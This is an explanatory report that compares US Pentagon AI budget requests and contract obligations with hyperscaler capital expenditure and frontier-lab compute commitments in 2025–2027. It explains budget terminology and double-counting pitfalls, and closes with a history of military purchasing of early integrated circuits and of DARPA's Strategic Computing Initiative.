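# Pentagon AI spending compared with private-sector AI investment

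## Which sums of money are being compared?

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, develops and buys artificial intelligence (AI) for purposes that range from sorting intelligence to guiding drones. Technology companies invest far more in AI each year than the military does. This gap is relevant to how much influence the US government has over the companies that build the most capable models, and to whether the military could build such systems itself.

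Claims about the gap tend to take the form "the Pentagon spends X on AI and Big Tech spends Y". They can mislead by a factor of ten even when both numbers are accurate. X might be money the administration has requested but Congress has not approved, or the maximum a contract could pay out. Y might be one year of construction spending, or two decades of promised payments for computing.

### One dollar in the Pentagon's budget

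If the Army wanted money for software to sort drone footage, the amount would first appear in the president's budget request, a yearly proposal to Congress. The request does not provide any money. Congress can raise the amount, cut it or eliminate the program, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the budget documents.

Congress next passes the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and approves programs and the amounts Congress may later provide for them. The act itself provides no money, though the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls it a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will fund. A headline that Congress has "approved" a military program may refer only to this act.

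The Army can't commit the dollar without an appropriation, which is a separate law. These laws usually come late. Since 1977 Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills by the start of the budget year only three times. It passed the Pentagon's main bill for fiscal 2026 on February 3, 2026, four months into the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). A stopgap law had kept most of the department running from mid-November through January, but it barred the Pentagon from using fiscal 2026 money to start research programs, so the Army's drone software would have had to wait if it was new.

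Once the appropriation is law, the White House budget office releases the money in portions. When the Army then signs a contract with a software firm, the money becomes an obligation, which the Congressional Budget Office defines as a legally binding commitment. Under the U.S. Code, defense research money stays available for two years, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives three years as the usual period for buying equipment. Money that the Army has not committed by the deadline lapses. As a result of these delays, the Pentagon entered fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion from earlier laws that it had not yet committed but still could.

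Payment, or "outlay" in budget language, comes last, sometimes years after the contract is signed. Suppose the administration requests a dollar in April 2026, Congress appropriates it in February 2027, the Army signs the contract in June 2028 and the firm receives the money in 2029. That dollar could correctly appear in a figure for any of those four years, and adding the four figures together would count it four times.

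Contracts also have a ceiling, the most the government may pay under them, but the government is committed to far less than that amount. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined federal AI contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. They found that the contracts' potential value was nearly thirteen times the sum agencies had obligated. Almost all of that potential value was in Pentagon contracts.

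Military AI has no single official definition. Denford and colleagues counted contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. This method can miss a drone that contains AI, and it can include the whole of a broad computing contract that mentions AI once. The biggest choice in defining military AI is whether to include autonomous weapons, which can multiply the total.

### Discretionary and mandatory money

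The Army's dollar was discretionary, meaning that Congress approved it in a yearly appropriations act. Almost all defense spending is discretionary. Other laws authorize mandatory spending, most of which goes to programs such as Social Security, where standing rules set who receives payments and how much they get.

In the past two years the administration has also sought mandatory money for the military through a procedure called reconciliation. Opponents can normally hold up a bill in the Senate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Reconciliation limits debate, so a simple majority is enough to pass the bill. The House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution that directs committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Senate rules also keep out provisions that don't affect the budget.

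Congress used the procedure in July 2025 to give the Pentagon $156.2 billion, which the department may commit at any time through fiscal 2029. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Pentagon then presented $113.3 billion of that sum as part of its fiscal 2026 request, although Congress had already enacted it as fiscal 2025 money. A reader comparing the two years' budgets could easily count the $113.3 billion twice.

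For fiscal 2027 the administration again split its request, into $1.1 trillion of discretionary funds and $350 billion of mandatory funds that it wants through reconciliation. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the mandatory part suited one-time increases and gave the department more flexibility over when to commit the money. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists only mandatory funds for the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal, the Pentagon's plan for its own computing infrastructure, so the plan depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed.

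### Whose 2026?

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Companies choose their own fiscal years. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, ended its fiscal 2026 in January 2026. "Spending in 2026" can therefore refer to three different twelve-month periods.

The research group Epoch AI, in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, put the growth of the largest technology companies' investment at 70 percent a year. At that pace, the companies' total for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September, would be about 12 percent below their total for the calendar year of the same name. That is a small error compared with mistaking a request for a payment. Comparing the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 with the companies' calendar 2026 creates a larger error, because the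 second period starts fifteen months after the first, and investment growing at that pace would almost double in that time.

### Four private sums

The private side has two important groups of companies, hyperscalers and frontier labs. Hyperscalers run computing at the largest scale. They are Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta, and some lists add Oracle, a database and cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Frontier labs develop the most capable AI models. Some, such as Google DeepMind, belong to a hyperscaler and use its machines. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that rent nearly all the machines they use.

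The independent labs depend on the hyperscalers' data centers to train and run their models. The hyperscalers depend on the labs to fill those data centers and to supply models that they resell to their own customers. The hyperscalers also own parts of the labs. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's investors, together with Nvidia. Anthropic also rents computing from a rival, SpaceX, which absorbed the competing lab xAI.

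Comparisons with the Pentagon most often represent "Big Tech" by the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, or capex. This is spending on assets that last for years, here mainly data centers, the chips inside them and the land beneath. It excludes electricity and wages, including the salaries of AI researchers. It also includes much that has little to do with frontier AI, because the same companies host websites and databases for other businesses and run the systems that choose which advertisements people see. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that hyperscalers publish no formal split between AI and ordinary cloud services, and that ordinary services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably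 had access to less than half the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Capex also covers data centers abroad. Companies define it differently, and only some include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

A frontier lab's operating costs are a different sum. Most of the money goes to staff and computing. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing, so it counts as an operating cost, whereas a hyperscaler's would be capex. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, about $50 billion according to Epoch AI, is an operating cost. Even two labs are hard to compare, because their accounting differs. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the computing. Until 2026, OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue from similar sales by Microsoft and paid for none of the computing, according to Epoch AI's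 *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Some computing spending may also shift from operating costs to capex. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centers.

Investment in AI firms, by venture capital funds or through the stock market, is money that a firm may spend next year or in five years. Some of it never reaches the firm, because investors may buy existing shares from other shareholders. A firm's valuation, the price investors put on the whole firm, is even further from spending, though it is often the largest number in a news story.

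Multi-year commitments to buy computing can be larger than everything else a lab reports. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion, or about 8 percent, falls due within twelve months, and the rest is due as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Comparing the full sum with one year of the Pentagon's budget would therefore be a mistake. The closest government equivalent is an obligation, which also binds the buyer, whereas a contract ceiling does not. These commitments are a risk for Anthropic because its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

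A company's forecast of its capital spending for the coming year looks more like a budget request, since both are plans. But management doesn't need a vote of Congress to carry out its plan, so the forecast is a much better guide to actual spending than a budget request is.

Revenue from AI is another quantity, and it is hard to define. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compared three widely cited figures for AI sales to businesses, all published in 2025, and found that they differed by a factor of 40. He judged none of them wrong, because they measured different things.

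### Counting the same computing twice

The private sums overlap, so adding them together gives too high a total. Suppose a cloud firm spends $100 million this year on a data center, and a lab rents all of it for five years at $30 million a year. This year the cloud firm reports $100 million of capital expenditure and the lab reports $30 million of operating costs, which add up to $130 million of "AI spending". But the rent repays the cloud firm for the building and its chips, so the total counts part of their price twice. Over the five years the total reaches $250 million, for a data center that cost $100 million to build plus whatever the firm paid to power and staff it.

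It gets worse if the cloud firm also buys a $30 million stake in the lab and the lab uses the cash for its first year's rent. Analysts call such arrangements circular financing, and the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, describes them as a defining feature of the current boom. Suppose, too, that the two firms announce the lease at its full value of $150 million. News reports could now mention all of the following:

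| Reported sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| The cloud firm's capex | $100 million |
| The lab's first-year rent | $30 million |
| The cloud firm's investment in the lab | $30 million |
| The lab's five-year commitment | $150 million |
| Total, if someone adds them | $310 million |

There is still one data center.

Counting spending at only one point in the chain avoids double counting. Epoch AI does this for chips by attributing rented computing to the cloud company that owns it, not to the lab that rents it. Similarly, when economists measure national output, they treat computing that one business buys from another as an ingredient of the final product, so its value enters the total once. A count of hyperscaler capex can also include the labs' salaries, which don't pay for data centers, but not their payments for rented computing, which would overlap with the capex.

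The Pentagon's AI spending and the companies' AI investment still overlap somewhat. When the Pentagon pays a hyperscaler for cloud services, or a lab for the use of a model, the payment is both military spending on AI and company revenue, some of which goes into new data centers. This overlap affects the comparison only slightly because military purchases are small relative to the companies' investment.

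## How much does each side spend on AI?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in calendar 2026. The Pentagon's largest AI request, for fiscal 2027, is $58.5 billion. Congress has not approved it, and the sum also covers joint command and control, a project to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the military services. In the table, "guided" means a forecast companies gave their investors.

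| Sum | Amount | Period | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon: AI | $1.8 billion | Fiscal 2025 | Requested | AI capabilities, data management, workforce development |
| Pentagon: autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Requested | Mostly drones and other vehicles without crews |
| Pentagon: AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | Includes $46 billion for computing infrastructure, spread over several years |
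| Federal AI contracts, mostly the Pentagon's | $7.2 billion | September 2023 to March 2026 | Obligated | Contracts with "AI" in the description |
| Pentagon: whole budget | $1,009 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted | Everything from pay to submarines |
| Four hyperscalers | $720–740 billion | Calendar 2026 | Guided | All capital expenditure |
| Four hyperscalers | $210 billion | July to September 2026 | Spent | All capital expenditure |
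| OpenAI | About $50 billion | Calendar 2026 | Budgeted | Computing, mostly rented |
| Anthropic | About $895 billion | Many years, up to 2045 | Committed | Mostly computing; not a yearly figure |
| Alphabet | $924 billion | Several years | Committed | Future purchases; not a yearly figure |

### The Pentagon's requests

The Pentagon requested a total of $874 million for AI in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024, but gave no total for fiscal 2023, according to Fox News.

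The Pentagon again asked for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. A spokesperson blamed the lack of an increase on the discretionary spending caps in the 2023 debt-limit deal between Congress and President Biden, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). When DefenseScoop asked which programs the money would pay for, officials could not immediately list them.

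The fiscal 2024 figure came from the research and development budget. If the Pentagon calculated the 2025 figure the same way, it left out any equipment containing AI that had moved from development into production. Deltek, a firm that analyzes government contracting, searches the Pentagon's procurement and research budgets for keywords and adds up the programs it finds. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* puts the fiscal 2025 total at $20.9 billion, almost twelve times the official figure. This total probably overstates AI spending because it counts whole programs that may only partly concern AI. The true amount most likely lies between the two figures, and nobody has published a good way to narrow the range.

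The $13.4 billion figure for fiscal 2026 is the Pentagon's total request for autonomy. According to the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked for the total AI request and how it compared with the year before. A senior official replied with the autonomy total and said this was the first budget to give autonomy its own section. Nobody at the briefing gave a total for AI, though a Navy official said AI would be in many of the Navy's weapon systems.

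Of the $13.4 billion, the official said $9.4 billion, or 70 percent, was for aerial vehicles, $1.7 billion for vessels on the water, and $210 million for ground vehicles. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million for underwater systems, which is misprinted in the transcript as $7.34 million. The remaining $1.2 billion, or 9 percent of the total, was for the software that lets these machines operate and work together, which is the part closest to AI.

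The category also includes machines that people steer remotely. The slide in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) calls it "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems" and notes that the amounts include reconciliation money. The Navy's purchases included three MQ-25s, drones that refuel other aircraft in flight. Some of these machines contain AI, but most of a refueling drone's price is for the aircraft itself.

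Even so, the $13.4 billion was soon reported as AI spending. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) described it as a record investment in "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy". Checking what the money is for takes some work because the Pentagon spread it over hundreds of programs. Sherman (2025) traced it in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, using a tool for searching budget documents.

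For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon went back to giving a figure for AI, but changed the category. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) asks for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control together, and itemizes most of it:

- $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal, the military's own computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to build AI, both commercial and in-house, into military equipment and office work
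- $2.3 billion for two command systems, the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network
- $2.2 billion for research and development on AI itself

These items total $57.3 billion, which leaves $1.2 billion of the $58.5 billion unexplained. Elsewhere, the same document describes the whole amount as investment in AI.

The 2027 request covers a wider category than earlier AI budgets, so the 2025 figure used for comparison should include joint command and control. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon sought $1.4 billion for joint command and control (C4ISRNET, 2024) and $1.8 billion for AI, a total of $3.2 billion if the two sums did not overlap. The request therefore grew about eighteenfold in two years, but almost all the growth comes from the computing infrastructure. Without it, the 2027 request is $12.5 billion, about four times the 2025 level, which is still fast growth for a military program.

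The $13.4 billion for 2026 is for drones, so the comparable 2027 figure is the $54.0 billion request for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The $58.5 billion for 2027 is a separate sum for data centers.

Most of the AI money for 2027 depends on a reconciliation bill. Besides the $46 billion, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to show how quickly the department can adopt AI in areas such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. The three items total $48.9 billion.

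### What Congress has provided

Congress has not enacted an exact equivalent of any of the headline AI figures, because appropriations bills assign money to accounts such as "Military Personnel, Army", and AI cuts across many of them. For fiscal 2025, Congress never passed a regular defense appropriations bill. The military spent that whole year under a stopgap law for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

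A few enacted amounts are available for particular programs. The computing infrastructure that the Pentagon now wants received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests drones with special operations troops, has $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon wants to give it $54.6 billion in 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The keyword method also provides one enacted total, about $23.3 billion for fiscal 2023, which is implied by Deltek's statement that its 2025 count was $2.4 billion lower.

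Fiscal 2027 began without a regular defense appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft in mid-November.

Contracts give a better idea of what the government has committed. The federal AI contracts that Denford and colleagues examined had a potential value of $91.8 billion, but agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion, or about $2.9 billion a year. This annual figure is closer to the Pentagon's own $1.8 billion figure than to the much higher keyword count. Growth was steep, as contracts from roughly the previous twenty months came to only $675 million. The $7.2 billion covers all federal agencies, but the Pentagon held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts.

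### What the companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the spending forecasts that the four hyperscalers give investors on their quarterly earnings calls. At the end of October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January the four had forecast a total of roughly $640 billion. By October they had added about $90 billion, which is more than the Pentagon's entire AI request for 2027.

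Other reporting on the companies' statements agrees with the tally. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same forecasts for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, but its chief financial officer gave the $170 billion forecast for the calendar year, so it needs no conversion. *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) gives the same upper limit for Meta and adds that the company spent $72.2 billion in 2025.

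In the third quarter, Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. The total of $210.2 billion was 84 percent more than a year earlier. By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, so they need to spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the last quarter to meet their guidance. They seem likely to do so, since that is close to what they spent in the third quarter.

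No firm has given a figure for its 2027 spending yet, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald, an analyst, thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, though this is an extrapolation. The companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell 70 percent to $62 billion over the twelve months to September. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta it was negative in the third quarter. The companies would have to fund another large increase from faster-growing revenue, savings or outside investors and lenders. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

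OpenAI's computing budget of about $50 billion should not be added to the same total, because much of it is rent for machines that other companies bought.

Long-term commitments don't belong in the comparison either, because the payments stretch over many years. Fortune put Anthropic's at about $895 billion in November 2026, slightly less than the figure in the company's amended filing. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not yet started. Either company's total is close to the annual American defense budget. But the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes within the first twelve months exceeds the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request.

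### The ratios

The midpoint of the four firms' guidance is $730 billion. In the third quarter, they spent about $2.3 billion a day.

| Pentagon request | Share of $730 billion | Time in which the four firms spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion (AI, fiscal 2025) | 0.25% | 19 hours |
| $12.5 billion (AI and joint command and control without the infrastructure, fiscal 2027) | 1.7% | 5 to 6 days |
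| $13.4 billion (autonomy, fiscal 2026) | 1.8% | 6 days |
| $46 billion (computing infrastructure, fiscal 2027) | 6.3% | 20 days |
| $58.5 billion (AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027) | 8.0% | 26 days |

Some of these percentages change when the years match. The $1.8 billion was requested for fiscal 2025, when the companies were spending much less. Fitzgerald notes that the companies spent 84 percent as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. The $1.8 billion is 0.7 percent of that. The 2027 requests should be compared with the companies' 2027 spending. If that reaches $1 trillion, $58.5 billion will be 5.9 percent of it and $46 billion will be 4.6 percent.

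The infrastructure money is also meant to last for several years. If the Pentagon committed it evenly over four years, that would be $11.5 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of what the four firms expect to spend in 2026.

### Do the flaws in the comparison change the result?

Both numbers in these ratios are open to dispute. Most obviously, the companies' capital expenditure is not all for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, and the rest went to other businesses such as retail and delivery. Even the cloud share includes ordinary computing. Alphabet, by contrast, told investors that the vast majority of its capital expenditure went into technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI.

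Excluding the companies' non-AI spending makes the Pentagon's share larger. The companies don't publish a split, so any percentage is a guess, but if only half of the $730 billion is for AI, the $46 billion rises from 6 to 13 percent of the companies' spending, and the $58.5 billion from 8 to 16 percent. The two sides would be equal only if AI made up 8 percent of the four firms' capital expenditure, which Alphabet's statement alone rules out.

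Some of the Pentagon's own AI spending is not visible, which also makes its share look too low. Part of it is inside weapons programs, as the gap between $1.8 billion and Deltek's $20.9 billion suggests. Part is in the operating accounts that pay for fuel, training and repairs. According to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, military commands buy most of their software with money from these accounts because the special appropriation for software is still a limited pilot. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he wants Congress to create a separate budget line for such purchases. His interest is a reason to be careful with that proposal, but it hardly affects his description of which accounts are used. He also mentions a June 2026 White House request for $67.1 billion of extra defense money. It included $5.1 billion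 for "cybersecurity and autonomy" with no breakdown, so an outsider can't tell how much of that is for AI.

Outsiders cannot count the AI spending in classified programs, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to close the gap. If only half of the hyperscalers' spending is for AI, as assumed earlier, that half comes to $365 billion. To match it, the Pentagon would need another $306 billion of AI spending on top of its $58.5 billion request. That is 30 percent of the entire fiscal 2026 defense budget. It is also 80 percent of the $384.3 billion that the Pentagon requested that year for all procurement and research, according to the Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* (2025). The same accounts have to pay for submarines, bombers, fighters and missiles, so there is no room for hidden AI spending on that scale.

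Other flaws make the Pentagon's share look too high. The largest Pentagon figures are requests, while the companies have already spent about 70 percent of the $730 billion. The private figure leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and every smaller company that builds data centers. It also omits wages and electricity, whereas the Pentagon's requests include some running costs. And it can miss what partners spend to build data centers for a hyperscaler. Meta, for instance, is funding only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas. Its partners are funding the other $33 billion or so, and Meta will lease the facilities from 2028 and 2029.

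The $730 billion doesn't measure how much anyone spends on advancing AI, because hyperscalers build mostly to serve paying customers and expect to earn the cost back. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company's computing would go toward training models, its core business, new products such as personal agents, and services for large customers. The Pentagon, by contrast, earns nothing from its data centers and must justify each one to Congress.

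The comparison changes most when the private side is narrowed to one frontier lab. The Pentagon's full $58.5 billion is larger than OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, but most of that sum is money for several years that the Pentagon may never receive. The Pentagon's $2.2 billion request for research on AI itself is about 4 percent of OpenAI's computing budget. That ratio is more relevant for comparing spending on new AI methods, although OpenAI also uses its computing to serve customers.

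The strongest practical objection to comparing the two sides' spending is that a buyer benefits from investment it did not fund. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion to develop a model and recovers the cost equally from a thousand customers. Each customer pays $10 million to use a model that cost $10 billion to develop. The Pentagon benefits in the same way when it offers its staff commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform. The spending ratio is therefore a poor guide to how good the military's AI is, though it is a better guide to who owns the machines and who decides what to build with them.

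All the corrections together would not reverse the result. A deliberately generous estimate for the Pentagon would combine the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and Deltek's $20.9 billion for AI in other programs. This would count all spending on autonomous and remotely operated systems as AI, and it would include Deltek's full figure even though many of those programs must already be in the two larger sums. It would also assume that Congress approves everything and that the Pentagon spends it all in one year. The total, $133.4 billion, is 37 percent of half the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Alphabet alone would still spend more than the Pentagon, even if a quarter of its capital expenditure had nothing to do with AI.

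A strict estimate, which counts only money the government has legally committed through contracts, puts Pentagon AI spending at an average of $2.9 billion a year. That is about 1 percent of what the four firms spent in 2024. The estimate misses AI in contracts that don't mention it, so the real share was probably a few percent, and no plausible correction would put the Pentagon ahead of the firms.

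### The whole defense budget is still larger

The Pentagon's entire budget for fiscal 2026 was $1,009.1 billion, including the reconciliation money it planned to use that year, according to the Department of War. The four firms' $730 billion is 72 percent of that. Measured over the same October-to-September year, the firms' spending would be about 12 percent lower, at roughly $640 billion, or 64 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

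Most countries spend less on their militaries than a single hyperscaler spends on its building program. Hong compared Meta's capital expenditure with estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which put military spending in 2025 at $954 billion for the United States, $336 billion for China, $190 billion for Russia and $113 billion for Germany. Meta's forecast capital expenditure is higher than Germany's military spending, and Amazon's and Alphabet's forecasts are each higher than Russia's.

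These comparisons make military investment look larger than it is, because defense budgets also cover costs such as pay and operations, which made up $534 billion of the $961.6 billion request for fiscal 2026. The closest military equivalent of capital expenditure is procurement plus research and development, since both buy things meant to last. The Pentagon requested $384.3 billion for these in fiscal 2026, about half of what the four firms expect to spend in calendar 2026.

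The administration wants to raise this sum to $756.8 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026). That would be slightly more than the companies' 2026 guidance. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill provides $285.6 billion for procurement and $203 billion for research, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republicans. Unless a reconciliation bill adds to it, the total would be $488.6 billion, about half of the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects the four firms to spend in 2027.

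## How did private spending on computing overtake military spending?

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and other electronic parts on one piece of material, usually silicon. By 1968 the government was spending almost thirty times as much on them, but its share of purchases had fallen to 37 percent because other customers' spending had grown even faster. The pattern recurred in computers, software and, most recently, AI supercomputers.

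### The first customer for chips

In the late 1950s each of the armed services paid for its own attempts to shrink electronic equipment. The Army alone spent $26 million, mainly at the electronics company RCA. None of these programs produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, built the first working one in 1958 without government money, although his company had military buyers in mind. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out how to mass-produce it.

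Private customers were slow to buy integrated circuits. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chip firm, decided against them for its new line of computers. NASA took the risk in 1962, choosing the circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) credits these two decisions with moving the circuits into large-scale production.

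The usual figures for the government's share come from the economist John Tilton. They cover NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the Federal Aviation Agency as well as the Pentagon. Tilton had to estimate the government's purchases for the first three years.

| Year | All integrated circuits sold | Sold to the government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
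| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Other estimates are lower. A trade article in Electronics World (1965) put the military's share in 1964 at about 65 percent, though that figure may leave out NASA. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, puts the government's share at 55 percent in 1965, compared with Tilton's 72 percent, and at only 10 percent by 1978. The share clearly fell, although the exact figures are uncertain.

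Early bulk orders lowered costs because chip makers got better with practice. Tilton estimated that production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, after ten doublings, when the firm has made about a thousand times as many chips, a chip costs between 3 and 11 percent of what it did at the start. The government bought the expensive early chips, and commercial customers arrived once prices had fallen. Many circuits cost more than $100 at first, but by 1965 industrial buyers could get some simple ones for a dollar.

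In the middle and late 1950s, the military also paid about twice as much on average as private customers for semiconductor devices, which include single transistors. High prices for the first integrated circuits again gave firms a reason to enter the business, and the government reduced their risk by paying them while work was still in progress.

In return, the military demanded parts that rarely failed and could withstand heat and radiation. A 1952 study had found that 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was not working satisfactorily because of faults in its vacuum tubes, the fragile glass components that transistors later replaced. The military gave suppliers detailed feedback on how their products performed and required each one to find a "second source", another American firm that could make an identical chip. To comply, suppliers had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge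 with competitors, so the rule spread skills through the industry as well as protecting the military if a supplier failed.

Military demand also drew in private research money. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce wrote that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of research and development spending, much of it the companies' own. As a Fairchild executive, he knew the business firsthand but also had a reason to present the government's money as well spent.

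The military influenced how soon firms could mass-produce chips, how reliable the chips had to be and how many firms learned to make them, but it did not decide what engineers invented, even when it was the only customer.

### From main customer to minor one

The government's share of all semiconductor sales peaked at 48 percent in 1960 and fell to 12 percent by 1977. Its purchases roughly doubled over the same period, from $258 million to $536 million (not adjusted for inflation), but total sales grew more than eightfold.

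Federal money also became less important to the computer industry. It paid for 59 percent of the computer research and development at seven leading firms between 1949 and 1959, according to Mowery. By 1966 the government had no more than a tenth of the computers installed in the United States. It remained an important buyer of the most powerful class of machines for longer, but its share of those purchases fell from more than 40 percent in 1972 to about 13 percent by 1980.

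The change went well beyond electronics. In *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a Congressional Research Service report, Sargent and Gallo (2021) write that the Pentagon once drove research and technology worldwide, largely because it invested so much. Neither the Pentagon nor the federal government as a whole is still the dominant funder.

By the 1970s military chips were often slower than commercial ones, although they could work in harsher conditions. Commercial firms had also become less willing to make them, because the military wanted special testing and a supply of the same chip for the whole life of a weapon, usually much longer than that of a commercial product.

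The Pentagon tried to catch up by funding a program for Very High Speed Integrated Circuits. It was planned to run for six years and cost just over $200 million, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Before it ended, Slomovic reported that the contractors had met the goals of its first phase, a fivefold improvement over the best laboratory chips of the time. Mowery judges that the program as a whole failed. Both may be right, because building the chips was easier than getting anyone to use them. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them, and contractors blamed weapons managers who were reluctant to risk a new and expensive part.

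The program had little influence on the rest of the industry. The Pentagon restricted commercial use of the technology because it feared the Soviet Union would copy it, while the contractors wanted to sell to the much larger civilian market. Intel refused from the beginning to take part. It paid for its own research and was about to release a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

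### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Between 1983 and 1993, the Pentagon made its most ambitious early attempt to direct AI research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, set out to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Congress was receptive because Japan had announced a large AI program and the Reagan administration was raising military spending.

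DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the founding plan, asked for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and estimated the first five years at about $600 million. The final bill for the decade was just over $1 billion. The plan proposed three military applications:

- a vehicle that could drive itself
- a "pilot's associate" to help the crew of a combat aircraft
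- a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group

The applications were supposed to advance the underlying technology by setting demanding targets. One target was to understand speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words in a noisy place, according to the Good Science Project. To meet such targets, researchers would have to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and then make the parts work as one system.

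Roland and Shiman (2002) conclude in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA's program of that name never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and they put much of the blame on management. Their history is detailed, though they never got full access to DARPA's records and the agency, which had commissioned the work, stopped paying for it before they had finished.

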